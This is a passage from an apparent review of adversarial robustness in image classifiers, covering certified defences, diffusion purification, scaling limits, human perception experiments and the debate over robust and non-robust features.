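Papers on robust networks usually report the networks' clean accuracy without including an ordinary network's score for comparison. Bunzel made the comparison for all 186 networks in his collection. The robust networks' mean clean accuracy was 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10 (under the ℓ∞ norm), 29.5 points below on CIFAR-100 and 17.9 points below on ImageNet.

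This gap is partly because the best ordinary classifiers use better architectures or more data. The robust networks scored 7.6, 17.5 and 8.5 points lower than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. About half of these comparisons use a similar architecture rather than the same one, though on ImageNet the architectures were always the same. The CIFAR-10 network that came closest to the best ordinary classifier, 4.3 points behind, combines a robust network with an ordinary one.

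The loss of accuracy that defences cause on ordinary images has shrunk as training sets have grown. Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network is 3.7 points below the best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison, and Wang and colleagues' ImageNet network is 7.1 points below. Reports of any new defence should give its accuracy both on ordinary images and under attack, since a designer can often gain robustness by accepting more mistakes on ordinary images.

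### Guarantees from random noise

Randomised smoothing is a certified method, so it proves a lower bound on robust accuracy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, classify many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and return the most common answer. If the leading class has probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, no perturbation with an ℓ2 size below

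$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 90% and $p_B$ = 10%, it gives 1.28 and −1.28, and the radius is 0.64.

The formula works because a perturbation can only move the centre of the noise cloud. The attacker's best case is a flat boundary at right angles to the direction of movement. If 90% of the cloud lies on the correct side of such a boundary, the centre is 1.28 standard deviations inside it, a distance of 0.64 here. Any shorter movement leaves most of the cloud on the correct side. The argument doesn't depend on how the network works, so it applies to any classifier.

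In practice the tester estimates $p_A$ from thousands of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high statistical confidence, not certainty. The network also has to recognise very noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Covering RobustBench's ℓ∞ budget this way would take a radius of about 6.1, which is the ℓ2 size of a change of 4/255 to all 150,528 values.

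Designers can also limit how fast a network's scores may change as the image changes. If the correct class leads by $m$ and that lead can shrink by at most $K$ for each unit of ℓ2 distance, no change smaller than $m/K$ can alter the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of such networks, reports that training on generated images also raises their certified accuracy, by up to eight points. In one set of measurements on CIFAR-10, each doubling of the training set added about 5%.

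RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255 includes a network with 32.24% provable robust accuracy. Its measured accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, very close to the proven figure. But its accuracy on clean images is only 44.73%, far below the leading network's 73.71% under attack. Certificates also depend on correct software. Talluri cites SoundnessBench, a benchmark that exposed bugs in three established verification programs.

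### Diffusion purification

Purification is meant to remove the perturbation before the image reaches an ordinary classifier. The best-known version, DiffPure, comes from *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Weili Nie and colleagues, 2022). It adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation, then uses a diffusion model to remove the noise and fill in what a natural image would probably contain. The amount of noise is a compromise, because too little leaves the perturbation in place and too much erases the details that distinguish one class from another.

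The method looked strong in early tests because it combines a long computation with randomness, two of the causes of masked gradients described earlier. According to Talluri, Kassis and colleagues (2025) found that those tests had used flawed gradients and had purified each attacked image only once.

A single trial underestimates the risk from an attacker who can try again. Suppose a perturbed image fools the system on 5% of runs. The defence would usually pass one trial, but an attacker who submits the image 50 times has a 92% chance of getting through at least once. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both flaws, robustness fell sharply, even with a majority vote over several purified copies. A second group confirmed the weakness using a method called DiffHammer.

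A diffusion model can also classify images itself. It adds noise to the image, removes the noise once for each class, assuming the image belongs to that class, and chooses the class whose reconstruction is closest to the original. Huang and colleagues note that such classifiers are adversarially robust and tend to make mistakes on the same images as people. However, computation grows with the number of classes, which has made full tests on ImageNet impractical.

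### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would solve the CIFAR-10 problem. They trained convolutional networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on between 5 million and 100 million generated images. They also varied the quality of the images, which they measured by Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. They then fitted formulas to the results, of which the simplest is

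$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E.$$

$N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training images. The β here is unrelated to the one in TRADES. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, and $E$ is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. In the full version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on the FID score, so poor images limit how much extra data can help.

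The formula fitted to high-quality images implied that network size and dataset size should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record-holders had used networks that were too large for their datasets. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million weights on the same computing budget as a previous leader with 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.59%, almost a percentage point higher than the earlier one. Their best network reached 73.71%, but training it took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations, a very large number for images of 32 by 32 pixels.

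Further scaling looks impractical. Even with perfect generated images, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that approaching this level would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of 2024. The estimate extends a curve by a factor of almost a billion beyond the largest training run, so the exact amount of computation is very uncertain. It also assumes that nobody finds a better training method or architecture. Wu and colleagues' transformer already beats the record-holder by a percentage point, though *Lipschitz Thinking* still cited the 74% figure as the best in October 2026.

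### How people did on the same images

A ceiling of 90% would be odd if people could recognise every attacked image, so Bartoldson and colleagues asked three people and GPT-4 to classify the 2,629 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Each also reported high or low confidence. The people later classified the unaltered versions too.

People classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 44.1% for GPT-4. On average, people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the originals. Assuming people would also correctly classify the 7,371 images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, almost exactly the predicted ceiling.

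The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four judges gave the original label, or if one gave it with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the judges chose the same wrong class. A picture of a horse, for instance, might now look like a different animal. The rest showed no clear object. A perturbation of 8/255 can change a CIFAR-10 image this much because the images are already small and blurry.

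| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 images without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises both scores but leaves the gap at about 17 points. The invalid images therefore explain why 100% can't be achieved, but not why the network scores lower than people.

The human figures are rough. All three people belonged to the research team, and nobody tested them on the 7,371 easier images. Their mistakes on the clean versions also account for roughly a third of the errors in the 90.46% estimate. So the close agreement with the predicted ceiling may be partly luck.

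A more basic problem is that the network faced a white-box attack, while the people faced only a transfer attack, with perturbations made for the network. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures don't measure how well people would perform under a direct attack.

### Can small perturbations fool people?

Nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer with respect to an image, so experiments on people must rely on transfer, testing them with perturbations computed on neural networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues computed perturbations against several ImageNet networks at once, changing each colour value by up to 32/255. They showed volunteers each picture for less than a tenth of a second, then a scrambled pattern that cut short further processing. The volunteers then chose between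 two labels, such as cat and dog.

People who saw the pictures only briefly made more errors on the perturbed versions than on the originals or on versions with the same perturbation added upside down. Both perturbations degrade the picture by the same amount, so the extra errors came from the pattern itself. The rise in errors was modest, far short of the near-total failure of an undefended network, and it depended on the brief viewing. With unlimited time, people could still see what the pictures showed. The perturbation budget was also eight times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet.

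Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two altered copies of one photograph side by side, such as a vase pushed towards "cat" in one copy and towards "truck" in the other, and asked which looked more like a cat. People picked the "cat" copy more often than chance, even when no colour value had changed by more than 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. The preference was weak and appeared as an average over many choices.

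The volunteers had to choose which of two vase images looked more like a cat, even if they saw no difference, and no one called the vase a cat. If the perturbation contains faint cat-like contours, those who chose the perturbed copy were arguably right, because it really does look slightly more like a cat. The experiment is good evidence that people and networks respond to some of the same faint patterns, but poor evidence that people share the networks' vulnerability, because the patterns that change a network's answer barely shift a person's preference.

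Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), cited by Bartoldson and colleagues, found that small ℓ2 changes to high-resolution photographs misled people much more readily when they were made against a robust network. Extra viewing time may not help people recover the right answer. So the claim that adversarial examples don't fool people holds mainly for those made against ordinary networks.

### When the right answer changes

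A classifier is wrong if it gives the same answer after a small perturbation has turned one object into another. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. The attacker changes what people see while the model's answer stays the same, which is the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example.

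Suppose a classifier sorts grey squares into "dark" and "light", and people draw the line at a brightness of 0.5. The dataset contains squares at 0.45 and 0.65 but none in between. An attacker can change a square's brightness by up to 0.1, which is enough to move either square to 0.55. If the classifier's boundary is at 0.5, it calls the brightened dark square light, as people would, but is marked wrong because the benchmark's label is still "dark". If its boundary is at 0.55, it gets a perfect robust score, apart from exact ties, but disagrees with people about every square between 0.5 and 0.55.

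A model can score higher on the benchmark by making this mistake, because the benchmark keeps the original label however the attacker changes the image. Gaps in the data make the mistake possible. If the test set also contained a light square at 0.52, no boundary could protect both it and the dark square at 0.45 against every permitted change. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no boundary can protect two images with different labels.

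Tramèr and Behrmann's team demonstrated the problem on handwritten digits, where the usual limits on the size of a change are large. They made small changes that led people to read a different digit but stayed within the limits that certain classifiers had been trained or proven to resist. The classifiers kept their original answers, which were now wrong. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples had made this kind of error more common.

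A defence that copied human judgement perfectly would lose points on RobustBench whenever an attack changed what people saw. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, Bartoldson and colleagues' 727 invalid images suggest a limit of about 93% for such a defence, well above today's best score of 75%. Those images make up 28% of their network's failures. In the other 72%, two of the judges, or one confident person, could still see the right object.

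## Do classifiers fail because they use features people do not?

When an attacked image fools a network but not people, the perturbation has changed something that affects only the network's classification. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that what changed is often a real pattern in the data. Training rewards a classifier only for accuracy, so it learns any pattern that predicts the label. Training does not favour a cat's ears over a faint texture that predicts "cat" equally well. If this is right, a network limited to the features people use should be harder to fool.

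### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. They take the case of two classes, with labels $y$ of +1 and −1, and scale each feature to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho$$

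It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it remains useful after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta \in \Delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

Suppose feature A takes the value +1 or −1 and matches the label on 80% of images, so its usefulness is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If a small perturbation can reverse it on any image, an attacker can make it wrong every time, and its usefulness under attack is −1. Feature B matches the label on only 70% of images, so its usefulness is 0.4, but the attacker can turn it from right to wrong on just 10% of images. Its usefulness under attack is therefore 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Adversarial training has to rely on B for this reason, although ordinary training favours A.

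These definitions involve human vision only through the choice of permitted changes, which people are supposed not to notice. Features that people use should therefore be robust, but other features can be robust too. The average colour of the background, for instance, is hard to change with a small perturbation.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, objects that the definition of useful, non-robust features is empty, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all real images. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition is loose, because a feature could count as useful and non-robust merely by mixing a robust signal with a fragile, useless one. They reply that their experiments rule this out as the explanation, since a new network would learn nothing from perturbations to the useless part.

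### Training on robust features alone

Their first experiment removes non-robust features from the training images, to see whether ordinary training then produces a robust network:

1. Train a network adversarially and record its activations in the last layer before the class scores.
2. For each training image, pick another image at random and adjust its pixels, in 1,000 gradient steps, until it produces nearly the same activations as the first.
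3. Give the adjusted image the first image's label.
4. Train a new network on these images in the ordinary way.

Because the starting image is random, its own content doesn't predict the new label. The only predictive patterns left should be those the robust network responds to. As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made a second set of images in the same way from an ordinary network's activations. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for two ℓ2 budgets.

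| Training images | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 0.25 | Accuracy at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Matched to the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Matched to the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from about 4% to 48%, which is good evidence that the data matter. At the larger budget, though, the new network was less than a third as robust as the adversarially trained one.

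The gap is wider under RobustBench's usual budget of 8/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. The network kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where adversarial training kept 61.6%. Those figures come from PGD, not AutoAttack. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) ran both attacks at 4/255 on a network trained on such images and measured 14.35% accuracy with PGD and 12.37% with AutoAttack.

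To find the cause, Crawford and colleagues built a third set of images from the activations of the network they had trained on robust features. The starting images barely changed in appearance, as happens when the activations come from an ordinary network, so this network evidently relied on non-robust features too. They explain that a dataset doesn't determine which features a network learns from it, because a network can build a robust-looking feature out of many fragile ones. This is a problem for any defence that only edits the training images to emphasise what people see.

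### Training on images that look mislabelled

In the second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues kept only the non-robust features. They took each training image, perturbed it until an ordinary network gave it a different label, and saved it with that label. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new network on these images and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled photographs.

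One version used random wrong labels, and the new network classified 63.3% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The other version always used the next class in the list as the wrong label, so every cat image carried a faint "deer" perturbation and the label "deer". A network that learned from the visible cats would label every test cat a deer and score close to zero. The trained network scored 43.7%, well above the 10% expected from guessing. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the network scored 87.9% with random labels and 64.4% with next-class labels, but these results are harder to interpret because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups.

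The result has held up well. In August 2019 the online journal Distill published six comments on the paper, with replies, introduced by *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two of the commenters were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the experiment. Crawford and colleagues later measured 62.0% and 33.4% on CIFAR-10. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) applies the method to five sets of biomedical images and concludes that such features are widespread there too.

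Faint traces of robust features explain some of the accuracy in the random-label version. A perturbation towards "deer" may contain a very faint trace of a robust deer feature, which helps when the visible content is unrelated to the label. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) trained a linear classifier on the random-label images using only provably robust features, and it classified 23.5% of the test images correctly. Training on the next-class images gave 6.81%, which is below chance. The next-class version is therefore much more convincing, although its accuracy is lower than that of the random-label version.

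Another commenter, Eric Wallace, showed in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* that networks can also learn from a model's training errors, or from its predictions on unrelated images. The perturbed images may therefore just pass on what the first network had learned. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but point out that the experiment works when the second network has a different architecture, so the images must be passing on features rather than a copy of the weights.

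Shared non-robust features would also explain why attacks transfer between networks. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran showed that an attacker can also find perturbations that contain no useful features. He trained ten more networks of the same design as the target and changed the attack so that each step pushed the target towards the wrong label while keeping the other ten on the right one. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, his attack still fooled the target 98.6% of the time, but it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD.

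He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations. The new network classified 2.5% of test images correctly and gave 75.9% of them the next class's label, so it had learned from the visible objects. When he used ordinary PGD, the network classified 23.7% correctly and gave 40.4% the next class's label. The visible objects still had more influence than the perturbations, but by a smaller margin, so how much a network learns from non-robust features depends on the details of the attack.

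Nakkiran also built a dataset with no non-robust features in any ordinary sense. Every image is all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With pixel values running from −1 to 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9. A ResNet trained on 10,000 of these images was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, a perturbation of 0.01 changed its answer on almost every test image. So a network can learn the same feature people would use and still be vulnerable to small perturbations.

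Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed non-robust features were the only cause of adversarial examples, and that fixing such bugs would still leave the vulnerability that comes from the features. That is a fair defence of their paper, but it weakens the case for human-aligned defences, because a classifier that used only human-aligned features would still have the vulnerability that comes from the bugs.

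How often real attacks exploit each weakness depends on the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a network and checked whether each successful perturbation also changed the output of four networks of the same design. They counted a perturbation as exploiting a bug specific to the attacked network if it changed the other networks' output by less than a tenth of the typical difference between the two classes. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 39.6% of successful attacks exploited such bugs at a budget of 3/255, but only 0.2% did at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share at 8/255 was 36.6%. More than a third of that network's remaining failures at this standard budget may therefore have little to do with which features it uses. The measure is indirect, since similar networks could share a defect that isn't a useful feature.

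They also estimated how large a perturbation has to be to change the features themselves. The average was 0.013, or about 3/255, for the ordinary network and 0.051, or about 13/255, for the adversarially trained one. Another training method, sharpness-aware minimisation, reduced the number of bugs but left this distance at 0.013, while adversarial training improved both.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) instead attributes adversarial examples to how networks store features. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so it cannot keep them fully separate.

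### Do non-robust features help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues doubt that non-robust features should count as features, because people's visual features are useful for much more than assigning labels. They trained some networks with labels on the robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They trained others on the same data without labels, using one of three tasks: matching two altered copies of an image, filling in hidden patches, or removing noise. They then trained a simple linear classifier on each network's activations and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with normal images.

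Both versions worked well when training used labels. In the worst of the four methods, the robust version still scored 0.791, while the non-robust version scored 0.307. Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between different architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the architecture was the same.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. This may be too strong, because they extracted the features from a network trained with labels, and a network trained without labels is unlikely to learn patterns that are mainly useful for predicting them. The features still predict the labels of new photographs, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues claimed. A more interesting, practical suggestion is that if shortcuts differ between tasks, adversarial training on several tasks at once might leave fewer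 of them.

### Why accuracy and robustness can conflict

If non-robust features really do predict labels, giving them up should cost accuracy. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a small model in which this cost is unavoidable. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1)$$

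With $p$ = 0.95, $d$ = 10,000 and $\eta$ = 0.03, the strong feature alone gives 95% accuracy. Each weak feature alone is nearly useless, because its mean is only 0.03 from zero and its standard deviation is 1. But averaging all 10,000 weak features reduces the standard deviation to $1/\sqrt{10{,}000}$ = 0.01, so the mean of this average is three standard deviations from zero, on the correct side. A classifier that uses this average is right 99.87% of the time.

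An attacker who can change every value by up to $2\eta$ = 0.06 can move the average of the weak features from $+0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, which reduces the accuracy of that classifier to 0.13%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy.

No classifier can do well on both measures, because it must follow either the strong feature or the weak group when they disagree. In ordinary data they disagree on a share $1-p$ of inputs, and the weak group is almost always right. Under attack they disagree on a share $p$, and the strong feature is right. The classifier can't distinguish the two cases, because a disagreement under attack from one class has the same distribution as an ordinary disagreement from the other.

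Suppose it trusts the strong feature in a share $s$ of disagreements. This costs about $(1-p)s$ in clean accuracy and gains $ps$ in robust accuracy. Contradicting both the strong feature and the weak group when they agree would cost more and gain less. If $r$ is the classifier's error rate on ordinary data, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\, r.$$

With $p$ = 0.95, each percentage point of clean accuracy given up allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. A classifier with 95% clean accuracy can also have 95% robust accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues also prove that, for slightly larger $\eta$, ordinary training gives a standard linear classifier over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training makes it rely on the strong feature.

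Real linear classifiers show a similar pattern. On handwritten digits, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels barely related to the label, while adversarial training gave them none. Ordinary training on only the pixels that correlated well with the label also produced a robust classifier. This is a simple case in which choosing the features worked as a defence, although the classifier was linear and the images were very easy to classify.

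In the toy model, no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, but this may not be true for photographs. People seem to come close to being both, and Ilyas and colleagues describe similar problems where a perfect and robust classifier exists but ordinary training doesn't find it. More data would never help in the toy model, because the data distribution itself makes accuracy and robustness conflict. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the accuracy gap has narrowed as training sets have grown, so at least part of it is probably due to a shortage of data.

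### Are the fragile features just fine detail?

Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies are the gradual changes that form large shapes and shading, and high frequencies are fine texture and sharp edges. Since adversarial perturbations often look like grain, one theory is that networks fail because they use high frequencies that people ignore. If so, blurring the image or training on blurred images should prevent most of these failures.

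The evidence doesn't support this simple version. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that the frequency pattern of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, rather than being always high-frequency or always low-frequency. It differs greatly between networks trained on CIFAR-10 and those trained on images from ImageNet. According to *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023), the pattern also depends on which frequencies the network relies on. On CIFAR-10, perturbations still greatly reduced accuracy after either their high or their low frequencies were filtered out.

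*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) reports a more consistent pattern across three datasets and four networks, in which perturbations are mostly in the upper part of the low-frequency range. It uses cosine similarity to compare the original and attacked images in each frequency band. This measure gives more weight to bands where the original image has little content, because the same change makes a bigger relative difference there. None of the filters tested could completely separate the perturbation from the image.

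Fine detail can also mislead networks without an attack. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with a robust one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Only the ordinary network was right on 5,002 of them, and only the robust one was right on 2,140. Removing high frequencies from those 2,140 photographs let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly.

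Some of that recovery is a selection effect, because accuracy on images chosen because the network misclassified them starts at zero and can only rise. Cropping 2% off the edges removed about a third of the images from the group, but roughly as many new ones joined it, which is consistent with many of them being borderline cases. A more informative test was to move the high frequencies of a misclassified photograph onto one that both networks had classified correctly. The second photograph then received the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. The fine detail therefore misleads the network only in combination with the rest of its own image, so no filter can single it out as harmful. A defence may still benefit from matching the band of frequencies that people use to recognise objects, which is narrower than removing fine detail.

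### How much of image space does each class fill?

Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation that doesn't depend on particular features. They define a network's "perceptual manifold" for a class as the set of all possible images to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. If the manifold for "cat" spreads through nearly all of image space, any photograph of a dog will be close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

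They sample the set by starting from random noise, with every colour value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They then adjust the image to raise the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 90%. After collecting up to a million such images, they measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

$$d_{PR} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}$$

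Here $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th of a set of perpendicular directions. If the samples vary equally along three of these directions and not at all along the rest, the ratio is 3.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a dimension of about 10, or 20 by a second method based on the distances between neighbouring samples. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower dimensions, but even the most robust were at about 250. On ImageNet, the dimension for an ordinary ResNet-50 was more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528. For CLIP, the dimension was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters.

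However, the sampling method nearly guarantees this result for a fragile network. If a tiny change is enough to turn noise into a confident "cat", the search stops almost where it began, and the samples are still noise. Noise varies equally in every direction, so a million images of pure noise, with no network involved, would have a measured dimension of about 3,063. Salvatore and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this explanation: for the networks with the highest dimensions, the distance from the starting noise was close to zero, and the samples had the flat frequency spectrum of white noise. For these networks, a high dimension mostly means that small changes are enough to produce a confident classification.

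The 90% threshold is a separate problem because it excludes many images that robust networks recognise. These networks are typically only 60–70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs they classify correctly. An attacker also doesn't need 90% confidence and only has to make a wrong class the most probable. For the networks with the lowest dimensions, the search moved the noise by an ℓ2 distance of about 24, while a perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74. Yet such networks still fail on more than a quarter of test images within that limit. Salvatore and colleagues checked that starting from photographs gives similar distances to starting from noise, but they didn't measure the dimension again in that check.

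The relation with robustness is also not very tight. One network had 43.21% robust accuracy, but its "frog" set still had a dimension of 3,016. Nobody had trained the 18 networks to lower the dimension of these sets, so adversarial training may have changed both dimension and robustness without one causing the other. A better test would be to train a network specifically to lower the dimension and see whether it withstands AutoAttack.

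The images are harder to dismiss as a product of the method. For most networks, the samples look like noise to people. But in one of the most robust networks, with 71.07% robust accuracy, the sets for horse, dog and deer had dimensions of only 80 to 140, and some searches that began with noise ended with a recognisable animal.

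## Are adversarially trained networks more human-like?

The recognisable animals that Salvatore and colleagues found came from a network trained to resist small perturbations, not to match human perception in any broader sense. Other experiments also suggest that adversarial training makes networks more human-like in several ways. If so, human-like features may be a result of robustness rather than its cause. But robust networks also classify many images differently from people, even when people agree with one another about what the images show.

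### Images that a network treats as the same

A ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 colour values of a photograph to 2,048 activations in the layer before the class scores, so many different images must produce nearly the same activations. If the network's features are human-like, those images should also look alike to people. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, tested this with representation inversion, the procedure that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robust training images. It adjusts a source photograph $x_1$ until its activations $R$ match those of a target photograph $x_2$:

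$$\min_{\delta}\; \|R(x_1+\delta) - R(x_2)\|_2$$

When a source image was adjusted to have almost the same activations as a target image in an ordinary ResNet-50, it still looked like the source. With a ResNet-50 trained against ℓ2 attacks, the adjusted image came to look like the target. The method also worked when the target belonged to a class missing from the training data.

They then limited how far the source image could move. The ordinary network's activations still got close to the target's, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the budget used in its training. Adversarial training had therefore changed the network's behaviour well outside the small regions that the training attacks covered.

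Engstrom's team judged the pictures by eye. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, asked paid participants. The researchers started each search from random noise and asked whether the result looked more like the target or the noise. For a robust ImageNet ResNet-50, people chose the target 99.5% of the time, compared with 5.3% for an ordinary one. This test is easy, since a faint trace of the target would be enough. In a harder test, people matched each result to one of three similar photographs. They were correct 97.1% of the time for the robust network, where guessing would give 33%. Only three people completed each survey, though they rarely disagreed.

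Robustness alone didn't determine how often people chose the target. On CIFAR-10, adversarially trained ResNet-18 and VGG16 networks had similar robust accuracies (50.9% and 48.4%), but people chose the target 96% of the time for the ResNet and 39% for VGG16. On ImageNet the robust VGG16 did almost as well as the others, so the effect of architecture depends on the dataset. Flipping, rotating and recolouring the training images helped some robust networks, but even stronger changes of this kind didn't help ordinary ones. In the early and middle stages of training, the best results came from combining adversarial perturbations with a contrastive task, in which the network learns without labels to match altered copies of the same image.

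Most of these comparisons used LPIPS, an automatic measure of how similar two images look. Its ranking of the networks was similar to people's, but its scores were much lower. The robust ResNet-50 scored 53.6% with LPIPS and 99.5% with people.

A search from noise finds a typical image that matches the target's activations, which may not be the worst one. Nanda and colleagues therefore added a term that rewarded the search for moving away from the target's appearance:

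$$\frac{\|R(x) - R(x_t)\|_2}{\|R(x_t)\|_2} - \lambda \,\text{LPIPS}(x,\, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the target and λ sets the weight of the new term. The scores fell to at most 3% for every robust CIFAR-10 network and at most 14% for every robust ImageNet network. LPIPS is itself computed by a neural network, so a search that maximises it may partly exploit that network's errors. Nobody surveyed people on these images, so the true worst case could be less bad than these scores suggest.

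In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) asked people to identify the objects in model metamers, choosing from 16 categories. In colour vision, metamers are physically different lights that look the same. A model metamer is an image that produces the same activations as a natural photograph at one layer of a network, and therefore at every later layer. The team generated these images from noise.

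The first ten networks tested were trained without attacks and included the two that ranked highest at the time on a benchmark for predicting brain activity. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and for the last layers they did little better than guessing. Changes to training, including adversarial training, made metamers easier to recognise. But in every network tested, metamers from late layers were still much harder to recognise than natural photographs. Some changes made metamers easier to recognise without making the network more robust.

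When people couldn't recognise one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of the mismatch between networks and people therefore seems to be specific to each network rather than shared.

### Steering people and neurons

If a network responds to images as people do, it should predict which small changes will affect people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo tested this in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (2023). Besides the changes already described, which simply misled people, they used robust networks to design changes that would make people report a chosen category. These too worked at sizes where researchers had presumed human judgement to be stable. This result is more convincing, because merely damaging a picture would make people miss the right category without leading them to a particular wrong one. It suggests that robust networks share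 some of people's weak spots.

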